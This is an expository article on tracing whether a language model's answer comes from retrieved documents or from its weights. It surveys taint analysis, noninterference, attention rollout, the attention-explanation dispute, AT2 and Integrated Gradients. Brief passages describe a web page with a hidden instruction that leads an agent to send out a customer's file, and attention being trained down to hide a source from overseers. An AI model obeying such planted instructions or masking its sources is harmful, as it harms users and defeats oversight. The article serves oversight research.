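# Tracing whether a language model's answer comes from supplied context or from internal memory

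## What it means for an answer to come from a document or from memory

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, using a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusted on a huge body of writing. When the model answers a question, the content of the answer can come from the context, meaning the text in the prompt, or from parametric memory, meaning what the model learned in training and holds in its weights. Many products are designed to rely on the context. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and places them in the prompt beside the user's question, so the model can answer from text it wasn't trained on.

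Putting a document in the prompt does not guarantee that the model uses it. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned, and that researchers still understand poorly how and when this happens. Her group found that altered documents swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly, even though retrieval is supposed to keep the changing facts current. Conflicts often pushed models toward the document in claim verification, while models relied more on memory in common-sense question answering, where conflicts were fewer.

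The difference matters to someone overseeing an agent (a model that acts through tools such as search and email). A page from the open web may be wrong, or an attacker may have planted it, and the model's memory may be out of date. The text of the answer rarely shows which source the model used. Taint analysis, an old method from software security, addresses questions of this kind by marking data from chosen sources and following the marks through a computation to its outputs. Whether it can help here depends on what "comes from" means, which is hard to define even in very small cases.

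### Three questions for a shop assistant

Suppose an online shop runs a RAG assistant.

- The refund case: a customer asks how long she has to return a lamp. The search step retrieves the shop's policy, which gives 37 days, a period the shop chose last week. The assistant answers "37 days".
- The memory case: a customer asks for the capital of Australia. The search step has nothing suitable and returns the refund policy. The assistant answers "Canberra".
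- The doubled case: a customer asks for the capital of Australia, and the search step returns a travel page on which Canberra is named as the capital. The assistant answers "Canberra".

The refund answer seems easy to trace because the number appeared only in the document. The other two answers are identical. In the doubled case, the travel page would have been enough for a model with no stored information about Australia, and memory would have been enough without the page. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The model may have used the page, memory or both, and the answer would be "Canberra" in every case.

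### Taint analysis in five lines

In 2010 Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, described the method in terms of a taint policy, which fixes where marks enter a program, how they spread and where the program checks them. A toy program has room for all of this:

```
1  d := read(document)
2  a := d + 2
3  z := d - d
4  if d > 30 then r := "long" else r := "short"
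5  send(a, z, r)
```

Suppose the document contains the number 37. Line 1 is a source, so the analysis attaches the label "document" to `d`. After that, the result of an operation carries a label if any of its inputs carries it. Line 2 therefore labels `a`, which is correct because 39 is computed from 37. This is called an explicit flow. The constant 2 has no label, so it adds none to the result. Line 5 is a sink, a point where data leaves the program or has an important effect, and the analysis checks which labels have reached it.

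On line 3, the rule labels `z` even though `z` is zero whatever the document contains, an error called over-tainting. Programs for x86 processors commonly create the same situation when they clear a register by combining it with itself, and Schwartz and colleagues note that some taint tools have a special case for this idiom.

On line 4, the tracker makes the opposite error and misses a real influence. The variable `r` receives the word "long", a constant the programmer typed, so a tracker that follows only copied data attaches nothing to it. But anyone who sees `r` learns whether the document's number exceeds 30. This is an implicit flow, in which the document affects what the program does without the program copying its content. Fixing the error is harder than it looks because a single run takes only one branch, and working out what depends on the choice requires reasoning about the branch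 the program did not take.

Labels had acquired their algebra long before, in 1976, when Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigned every piece of data to a security class and arranged the classes in a lattice. A lattice is an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, their join. If a class is a set of sources, the join is just the union: a computation on a medical record and a financial record yields something in the class {medical, financial}. The class of a result $f(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the join of the classes of all its inputs,

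$$\underline{a_1} \oplus \dots \oplus \underline{a_n},$$

and Denning assumes that this holds whatever $f$ does with them. That assumption costs little in ordinary programs and a great deal in language models.

Denning's lattice also covers implicit flow. If `b` starts out nonzero, checking it after the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0` reveals whether `a` was zero, even when the assignment didn't run. So `b` must take on the class of `a` in either case. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* then turned the lattice into a check that a compiler can use to prove, before a program runs, that its public results cannot depend on confidential input.

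### The property that labels approximate

Labels are bookkeeping. The property they stand in for received its standard definition from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, under the name noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, let $w$ be any sequence of commands, $w_u$ what user $u$ sees after it, and $p_G(w)$ the same sequence with the commands of group $G$ struck out. Then $G$ does not interfere with $G'$ if

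$$[[w]]_u = [[p_G(w)]]_u \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and all } u \in G'.$$

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, use a compact version for circuits with public inputs $X_p$ and secret inputs $X_s$:

$$\forall X_p, X_s, X_s':\; f(X_p, X_s) = f(X_p, X_s').$$

If we change the secret in any way and hold everything else fixed, the output stays the same. Both formulas compare two runs. Taint analysis is attractive because it is meant to provide the same information from a single run.

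Taint analysis is approximate. It is a sound over-approximation if it labels the output whenever changing only the source could change the output. It may also label outputs that the source cannot affect. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AND gate, $y = a \cdot b$, where $a$ is labelled and $b$ is unlabelled and happens to be 0. The output is 0 whatever $a$ is, but the plain rule still labels it. A sharper rule that looks at values as well as labels avoids this false label but not every one. For example, $y = (c \cdot d)\cdot(\bar c \cdot d)$, where $\bar c$ is the opposite of $c$, is always 0. If $c$ is labelled and $d$ is 1, the sharper rule still labels $y$, because it is applied to each gate separately and so misses that the two halves can never both be 1.

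Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) point out in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* that a summary in which every input of a function flows to every output is sound by construction, but it is also the summary most likely to cause false alarms. Soundness also depends on what counts as a flow. Their checker for Go programs leaves out implicit flows. In their running example, a function returns an error only when the request body is empty. The checker reports that no data from the request reaches the return value, although the request clearly interferes with it by Goguen and Meseguer's standard.

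### How a transformer moves information

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The model keeps a running vector at every position, called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is, at any point, the sum of the original token's vector and everything earlier layers have added.

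A layer has two parts. In the attention part, several heads work side by side. A head computes a query vector $q_t$ for the position $t$ it is updating, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each position $i$ up to and including $t$. It then computes

$$s_{ti} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{e^{s_{t1}} + \dots + e^{s_{tt}}}, \qquad o_t = W_O\,(a_{t1} v_1 + \dots + a_{tt} v_t),$$

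where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $W_O$ is a matrix of weights. The middle step, called softmax, turns the scores $s_{ti}$ into positive numbers that add up to 1. The attention weight $a_{ti}$ sets how much position $t$ takes from position $i$. The value vector sets what it takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, and this is why reading and use can come apart. A model reads a span when it attends to it, and uses the span when the output depends on it. A head can put a large weight on a token whose value vector contributes next to nothing.

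The other part of the layer is the feed-forward network. It takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation of this as a memory lookup. The columns of the first matrix detect patterns, and the rows of the second hold what the layer adds when a pattern is present. On this interpretation, a pattern for "capital" and "Australia" triggers a row that pushes toward "Canberra". Augenstein's group, however, could remove most feed-forward neurons in the layers they examined without much change in the predictions, and suspects that the attention weights store knowledge as well, so parametric memory has not been located in any single block of weights.

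After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into next-token probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models (2026)* explains that the final position is used because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole input.

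In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another, because feed-forward networks and normalisation (a rescaling step) act on each position separately. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Sightline* to prove that small changes in a document reach the answer only through attention. Hybrid models need separate treatment because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information between positions.

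The same structure also changes the problem of implicit flow. The forward pass of the transformer described here contains no `if` statement. Where an ordinary program would branch, an attention head computes weights and multiplies by them, so a propagation rule can follow the arithmetic that determines what is copied. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, a position affects a head's output through both its value and its key. A document can therefore affect the answer by drawing attention away from other text, even if none of its own content appears in the answer. Ordinary implicit flow still occurs outside the model, when an answer determines which tool an agent calls next.

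### Why the plain rule labels everything

Suppose we label each token of the prompt "question" or "document" and apply Denning's join at every step. The exponential inside softmax is never exactly zero, so a head gives some positive weight to every position it can attend to. Its output is then a function of all those positions and takes all their labels. With full attention, the last position carries both labels after one layer, so every token of the answer does too.

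The verdict is "question and document" in the refund case, the memory case and the doubled case. It misses nothing, but it would be the same if the document were a page of random digits.

According to Xu and colleagues, existing analyses of programs that call language models either assume that every input in a prompt reaches the output or use a second model to judge each call. In calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, they found that 12–14% of the inputs placed in prompts did not reach the output, so the blanket assumption is right most of the time on a single call. But a false label stays with the data and spreads to whatever the program computes next, a build-up known as label creep. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary (2026)* applied a stricter test, whether attacker-controlled text in a prompt could get through the model's response to a dangerous operation in the surrounding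 program. It could in 110 of 353 pairs of input and operation, so a rule that flagged every pair would raise 243 false alarms. A lower rate is expected in this study because the text has to get through the host program's code as well as the model. Systems that track labels around the model without looking inside it, such as FIDES, also have to start from the blanket assumption.

Labels don't identify answers that come from memory either. The weights are like a program's constants, since training fixed them before the run and they are the same for every prompt. Schwartz and colleagues leave constants unlabelled, and Denning allows them to be in the lowest class. Under that convention memory has no label, and "Canberra" in the memory case carries only the labels of the question and a refund policy. If the weights were labelled instead, every matrix multiplication would add their label and every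 answer would carry it. Even "37 days" would, because the model needs its weights to parse the customer's English, find the number and copy it. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argued that a proper treatment of causes has to count the program itself as an input. That is correct for language models, but it doesn't help distinguish the three cases.

Recall also resembles a case that taint analysts have debated for years. Schwartz and colleagues discuss a program that uses its input as an address to look up an entry in a table. The entry is clean, but the input determines which entry is read. If the analysis leaves the result unlabelled, an attacker can steer the program to any entry undetected. But labelling the result triggers an error on every non-trivial run of tcpdump, a network tool that uses the first byte of a packet to choose a printing routine. The question "What is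 the capital of Australia?" works much like such an address, because it selects "Canberra" without containing it.

### Would the answer change if the evidence changed?

Asking whether an answer depends on the supplied evidence is more tractable than trying to label what comes from memory. Write the answer as $y = f_\theta(q, e)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q$ for the question and any instructions, and $e$ for the supplied evidence, such as retrieved documents. We can then hold $\theta$ and $q$ fixed and ask whether $y$ would change if $e$ did. Because systems often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, a fair comparison uses those probabilities or the most likely answer. Anything in the answer that does not depend on the evidence comes from the weights and the question.

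Keeping the question $q$ separate from the evidence $e$ is essential because even an answer from memory depends on the question. In the memory case, changing "Australia" to "France" changes the answer to "Paris". If the whole prompt counted as one source, every answer would count as coming from the context, and the distinction would be useless. The question and the evidence also differ in trustworthiness, since the user typed the question, while the evidence came from wherever the search step found it. They are harder to separate when a user pastes an article into the question, and someone then has to decide by hand which part is evidence.

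Noninterference as defined above is too strict for this purpose. A model that satisfied it for all $q$, $e$ and $e'$ would never respond to a document, and RAG would be pointless. An overseer wants a verdict on one recorded answer, which requires choosing an alternative $e'$ to compare with, and that choice matters a lot. The table shows the results expected from how the three cases are set up, not measured results.

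| Case | Plain taint label | Document deleted | Document replaced by one with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | question, document | answer changes | answer changes |
| Memory | question, document | answer stays | answer may change |
| Doubled | question, document | answer stays | answer may change |

Deletion singles out the refund case, but neither intervention distinguishes the memory case from the doubled case. A page that names Sydney as the capital might change the model's answer in both, which would show only that the model can follow a document on this question, not that it followed the travel page.

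If deleting the document changes the answer, the document mattered, but it may not have supplied the fact. For example, when the shop's instructions tell the assistant to answer only from retrieved text, it will refuse to answer once the travel page is deleted, even though "Canberra" is stored in its weights. A page about Australia's Parliament House that never names the city could also prompt the model to recall the name. So a changed answer justifies inspecting the document, but it is weak evidence that memory played no part.

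If the answer stays the same after the document is removed, that is even weaker evidence of where it came from. The model may have used memory alone, or it may have used the document on the recorded run and memory only once the document was gone. A second retrieved page might also have contained the same fact. In the closest measurement, Xu and colleagues tested removing single spans from prompts with duplicated content. Removal scored between 54.0% and 68.8% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true flow ranks above a randomly chosen non-flow, where 50% is guessing. Both copies were in the prompt, so the result applies only by analogy when one copy is in the document and the other is in memory. If anything, that case is harder, because an experimenter can delete both copies from a prompt but has no equally clean way to delete one fact from the weights. Augenstein notes that editing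 a model's knowledge can alter more than the editor intended.

### Support is not the same as cause

Many assistants print citations, which can support an answer without showing where it came from. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates these two ideas. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports the answer by stating it in the same words, paraphrasing it or entailing it. This doesn't depend on how the model works, so the same citations would still be good if a different model gave the same answer.

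Contributive attribution concerns how much a source causally contributed to a model's answer. Worledge and colleagues define it by comparing the model with one trained without the source. Their formal definition covers only training data, and they leave text in the prompt to an appendix. The idea extends easily to text in the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation because it requires running the model again rather than retraining it.

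They also consider what should count as a change in the answer. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed if, without it, the model would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which has the same content. A different measure uses the probability the model assigns to its original answer, which can change even when the answer's meaning does not. In the doubled case the two measures may well disagree, since deleting the travel page could make "Canberra" slightly less probable but still leave it as the answer.

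The refund policy both supports and causes "37 days". In the memory case, the policy neither supports nor causes "Canberra", though an atlas that nobody retrieved would support it. In the doubled case, the travel page supports the answer, so citing it would be correct, but the citation would not show whether the model used the page. A document that causes an output without supporting it is the dangerous combination for security. A web page with a hidden instruction to forward the customer's file may cause an agent to send the file even though the page supports no statement in the answer, and a tool that checks citations would not detect this.

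Test builders must decide how to score the doubled case, and so far they have done it differently. *Ghost in the Agent (2026)*, which evaluates an agent tracker called NeuroTaint, excludes from genuine flow some outputs that were "recoverable from general model priors", meaning that memory could have supplied them. Xu and colleagues count an input as reaching the output if the output visibly reflects its content. Someone labelling the travel page by that definition would find "Canberra" in both the page and the answer, could not see the model's memory, and would probably mark a flow. The same answer could then be a false alarm in one test and a correct detection in the other.

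## Attention rollout, which follows attention weights through the layers

The plain taint rule passes on a full label whether an attention weight is 0.9 or one in a million, so every answer ends up labelled with the whole prompt. The natural fix is to pass on the weights themselves. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced a simple way to do this, called attention rollout. Researchers have since found serious faults in it, but its assumptions are easy to see, and later methods based on it still make some of them.

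Reading the weights of a single layer isn't enough. In the first layer each position holds only its own token, so attention to position 5 is attention to token 5. From the second layer on, position 5 holds a mixture of whatever it took from earlier positions, and a weight on it no longer points to one token. Rollout traces the mixtures back to the input. It averages the heads of a layer into one matrix $W$, whose row $t$ contains the weights that position $t$ gives to every position. To represent the residual connection, the step that adds a layer's result to the residual stream, rollout averages $W$ with the identity matrix $I$. It then multiplies the layers together:

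$$A_\ell = \tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \tilde A = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

The last row of $\tilde A$ gives each input token's share of the position that produces the answer.

### Three tokens and two layers

Take a prompt with one document token, one question token and a final token at the answer position, and suppose the attention matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

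After averaging with the identity, the answer's row in layer 2 is (0.05, 0.35, 0.6), and the rows of layer 1 are (1, 0, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.1, 0.15, 0.75). The document's share is therefore

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.215.$$

Each term is one route from the document to the answer position. In the largest, 0.105, the question position attends to the document in layer 1, and the answer position attends to the question position in layer 2. The last layer's attention weights alone would not show this route, since the answer position gives the document a weight of only 0.1 there. The same calculation gives a weight of 0.335 to the question and 0.45 to the answer position's own token.

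Abnar and Zuidema also proposed a variant, attention flow, that treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from the answer position down to each input token. A route now carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows. The document gets 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.45. The results no longer add up to one, because the calculation handles each token separately.

| Calculation | Document | Question | Answer position |
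|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 alone | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.215 | 0.335 | 0.45 |
| Rollout without the residual connection | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Attention flow | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

To test rollout and flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, they compared the word rankings from this test with those from raw attention, rollout and flow. Raw attention agreed well with the test in the first layer, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and not at all in the third (−0.11). In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

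These results look good, but the task was narrow and the model was small. On a DistilBERT model already fine-tuned to judge sentiment, the last-layer correlation with gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word) was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that neither method had been tested on a benchmark that defines relevance independently of the network under study. It left flow out of its experiments because of the computation required. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the prompt length multiplies flow's computation by about sixteen, which rules it out for long retrieved documents.

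### Rollout beside taint analysis

Both methods pass marks along the same edges. An entry of $\tilde A$ is positive exactly when some route connects the two positions, so labelling every positive entry reproduces the plain taint rule. Rollout also gives each label a strength. Deciding whether a document counts as a source then requires a threshold on that strength. Abnar and Zuidema intended rollout for visualisation and debugging, and they did not set one.

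A different way to thin out the labels is to keep sets and drop the weak edges. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, define something close to this. They give each position $t$ in layer $\ell$ an information set $I(t,\ell)$ of input positions, starting from $I(t,0)=\{t\}$. In the main mode of their model, each head contributes only the set of the position it attends to most, $s_i(t)$:

$$I(t,\ell+1) \subset I(t,\ell) \cup \bigcup_i I(s_i(t),\ell).$$

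If we treat the three-token example as having one head, this rule puts the document in the answer's set, because the question position attends most to the document and the answer position then attends most to the question. If the question's first row of weights were (0.4, 0.6, 0), the document would drop out, although it would still have a positive rollout share. The rule is therefore a set-valued version of rollout, much like Denning's union of labels with most of the edges removed. But Yu and colleagues built it to estimate how many parameters a transformer needs for a given task before anyone trains it. Another of their modes, in which a head gathers the whole sequence, returns every position. They derived the modes from synthetic tasks and say that their relevance to real models still needs checking, so the rule is not a sound basis for ruling out a document as a source of the answer.

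Rollout uses the attention weights but ignores the value vectors, so it doesn't account for what each head writes. If two heads write opposite vectors that cancel, rollout still credits both. It also has no term for the feed-forward networks, and each row of $\tilde A$ sums to one over the input tokens, so rollout cannot attribute any of the answer to memory stored in the model's parameters. In the memory case, it divides the whole answer among the refund policy, the question and the other prompt tokens. The 0.45 at the answer position in the example is the share of the last prompt token, which is often just punctuation or a formatting marker, and should not be read as memory's share.

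The fixed total also distorts comparisons between documents. A longer document's share is summed over more tokens, and adding an irrelevant page reduces the share left for other text. A hidden instruction of twenty tokens in a prompt of ten thousand could determine which tool an agent calls and still receive a tiny share.

### Why the fixed half fails in current models

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that it would favour the start of the text in decoders, the design behind today's language models, because later tokens are hidden from earlier ones. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without the residual connection, the product of the attention matrices converges on the first token as layers accumulate, regardless of the text, and the share of every other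 token shrinks exponentially. This happens because every position can reach the first token, directly or through others, while the first token can reach only itself. The third row of the table already shows the drift after two layers.

Adding the identity at a fixed half hardly helps. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, compared rollout with measured influence in ten decoder models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. Their distance measure is the average fraction of the prompt's length over which one would have to move the shares to make the two profiles match. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mean distance was 0.62 for rollout without the residual connection and 0.60 with the fixed half. It fell to 0.09 when they measured how much attention really adds in each layer, using the lengths of the vectors:

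$$\lambda_\ell = \frac{\lVert X_\ell\rVert + \lVert \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\rVert - \lVert X_{\ell-1}\rVert}{2\lVert X_\ell\rVert}.$$

Here $X_{\ell-1}$ and $X_\ell$ are the residual stream before and after the attention update, and $\lambda_\ell$ replaces the one half on $W_\ell$, leaving $1-\lambda_\ell$ for the identity. If the stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, $\lambda_\ell$ is about 0.05. In the three-token example, setting $\lambda_\ell$ to 0.2 in both layers reduces the document's share from 0.215 to 0.07. The attention weights are the same in both calculations, so the share depends heavily on the original method's untested assumption about the residual connection.

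Herasimchyk and colleagues matched average influence by position over many texts, so their close fit does not show that rollout can detect an answer's source. For five of the ten models, they obtained the fit after removing the content-dependent part of the attention scores. Such a calculation would give the refund policy and a page of random digits the same share if they were in the same place.

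### The dispute over attention as explanation

An older doubt about whether attention weights explain an output at all also applies to rollout. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with a single attention layer on top.

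Neither held consistently. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving a word out. On questions about news articles, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.16. Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights as different as possible from the real ones that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the verdict. A heat map of the original weights would suggest to a user that "waste" was responsible, but a map highlighting "was" would fit the output just as well. In some cases, such as when a network recognised diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are decisive, changing the attention weights did change the prediction.

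Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, independently of the network that normally computes them. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so unsurprisingly, many sets of weights produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

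Wiegreffe and Pinter offered stricter tests. One replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word. On two news tasks this barely changed performance (on one, F1, a score of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so those tasks could not be used to learn anything about attention. Another test gave the learned weights to a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, that network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a rival model trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words. The learned weights therefore carried information about which words matter. But the rival models predicted about as well as the originals, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this is a reason for caution for anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation,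 as opposed to a plausible one.

A plausible account is of little use for tracing sources, because it's easy to tell a plausible story in which "Canberra" came from the travel page. Their concession on the correlations therefore matters more here than their objection to the search. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a worse case, in which a training method lowers the attention on chosen words while the model demonstrably still relies on them. An overseer who suspects that a developer wants to hide a source therefore can't take low attention on it as evidence that the model didn't use it.

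The same work points out that the dispute mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers. Their word vectors already mix in the rest of the text before attention is applied, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the problem. Transformer vectors are also mixed this way after the first layer. Attention in transformers limits where information can flow, but Xu and colleagues proved that a head can attend heavily to a span without the output using it.

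### Measuring what the heads write

One fix is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) wrote a head's output as a sum of terms $\alpha f(x)$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f(x)$ is the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. They measured each term's contribution by its length, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$. If the answer position gives the question a weight of 0.7 and the document 0.1, but their vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4, the contributions are 0.35 and 0.4, so the document contributes more by this measure.

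This happens in BERT, an encoder model. Earlier studies had found that it gives very large weights to the separator tokens between passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors multiplied by those weights were small, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length, so the tokens contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). In a German–English translation model, the new measure also matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did. However, it ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out both count in full.

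Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, take direction into account and include the feed-forward networks. At each point in the model, several vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ add up to a result $y$. They score each one by its closeness to the result,

$$\max\bigl(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\bigr),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, and they divide by the total so that the scores sum to one. Starting from the final vector, the method works down through the layers and keeps only the connections above a threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.04. What remains is a small graph of routes from the prompt to the prediction.

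Ferrando and Voita compared the routes in GPT-2 Small with heads that others had found by activation patching, which swaps internal values between runs. For sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the routes contained mostly the same heads. They also contained several heads that are active on almost any text. Subtracting the routes for a contrasting sentence removed these. The calculation took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

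This is the first method here that could attribute part of an answer to memory, because it gives feed-forward networks a share of the importance. That share is hard to interpret, since a feed-forward network also processes what attention has just brought in from the document. Ferrando and Voita also score each network as a single block, which they say raises its importance relative to individual heads. A large score would therefore be expected for "37 days" as well as for "Canberra".

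The routes can also miss an influence. Suppose the vectors (4, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1). The formula gives the third vector all the importance and the first none, even though removing the first would change the sum to (−3, 1). The method also treats the attention weights as fixed for each prediction. If a document changes the answer by drawing attention away from the shop's instructions, the routes show where attention went but not why.

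### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave up on deriving the right combination of heads and fitted it to data. Their method, AT2, adds up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to a source $s$, such as a sentence, in every head $h$ of every layer $\ell$, with one learned coefficient per head:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s).$$

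They found the coefficients by running each of 2,000 training examples 32 times, with a random half or so of the sources masked out each time. They then chose the $\theta_{\ell h}$ whose scores best predicted how the probability of the original answer changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

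The learned coefficients make a large difference. When Phi-3.5-mini was asked for a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, it answered 21 yards and listed all three of his distances. Averaged attention scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest, while AT2 picked out the tokens related to the answer. Across four collections of summarisation and question-answering tasks, AT2 predicted the effect of removing text better than averaged attention or gradients did. It roughly matched a method that, for each answer, fits a separate model and needs at least 32 extra runs. Coefficients trained on generic instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

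Unlike rollout, AT2 counts only direct attention from the answer's tokens and doesn't trace attention through the layers. In the worked example, nearly half of the document's share came through the question. AT2 captures that indirect route only if some head's direct attention happens to correlate with it. The evidence for AT2 is that its scores predict what happens when text is removed. It therefore learns to measure influence as the effect of removal, so a travel page that repeats what the model already knows may score low.

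A high AT2 score takes little compute to obtain and is a fairly good reason to inspect a retrieved page first. A low score is harder to use because the same score need not mean the same thing in two prompts. Training rewards correlation within each example, which stays the same if all the scores for that example are doubled. Without further calibration, no score is low enough for an overseer to conclude that the page played no part and the answer came from memory.

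## Gradient methods, from MIRAGE to Geometric Information Flow

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. For a language model, the output is usually the probability of the next token in the answer, and the input is the embedding of a prompt token, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. One backward pass computes the gradients for the whole prompt by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the answer back to the prompt. The chain rule covers every operation, so the gradient includes the effects of the value vectors and feed-forward networks that rollout leaves out. It also includes the effect of a document that draws attention away from other text.

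The five-line toy program shows where gradients improve on plain taint analysis and where they fail. On line 3, `z := d - d` has the derivative 1 − 1 = 0, so a gradient correctly gives the document no influence on `z`, where plain taint analysis attached a label. On line 4, the program checks whether `d` is above 30. Changing 37 to 37.1 doesn't change the result, so the derivative is again zero, but the document does influence the result and the gradient misses it. Transformers contain nothing as abrupt as an `if` statement, but softmax comes close when one score is far above the rest, and this is the main weakness of gradient methods.

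### Integrated Gradients and the choice of a blank

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a compact example of the problem. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, even though $f$ would be 0 rather than 1 if $x$ were 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for "nothing there", to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

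$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the input gets 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network instead of one.

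To separate a retrieved document's contribution from memory's, the baseline can blank out only the document. $F(x')$ is then what the question and the weights produce on their own, and by completeness the scores of the document's tokens add up to the change that the blanking makes. As Xu and colleagues point out, any baseline that differs from the prompt only in the span under study gives the deletion test's result, spread over tokens, so memory can still hide the document's influence. In the doubled case, if the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 with the travel page and 0.95 with the page blanked out, the page's tokens share only 0.03.

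Two retrieved pages that contain the same fact are easier to handle. Let $F = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, where each $x$ is 1 if its page is present. A baseline that blanks both pages gives each an attribution of 0.5, while one that blanks only one page gives that page 0, because the other keeps $F$ at 1. A well-chosen baseline can therefore give credit to a duplicated page, but no baseline can give credit to memory, because memory is not part of the input.

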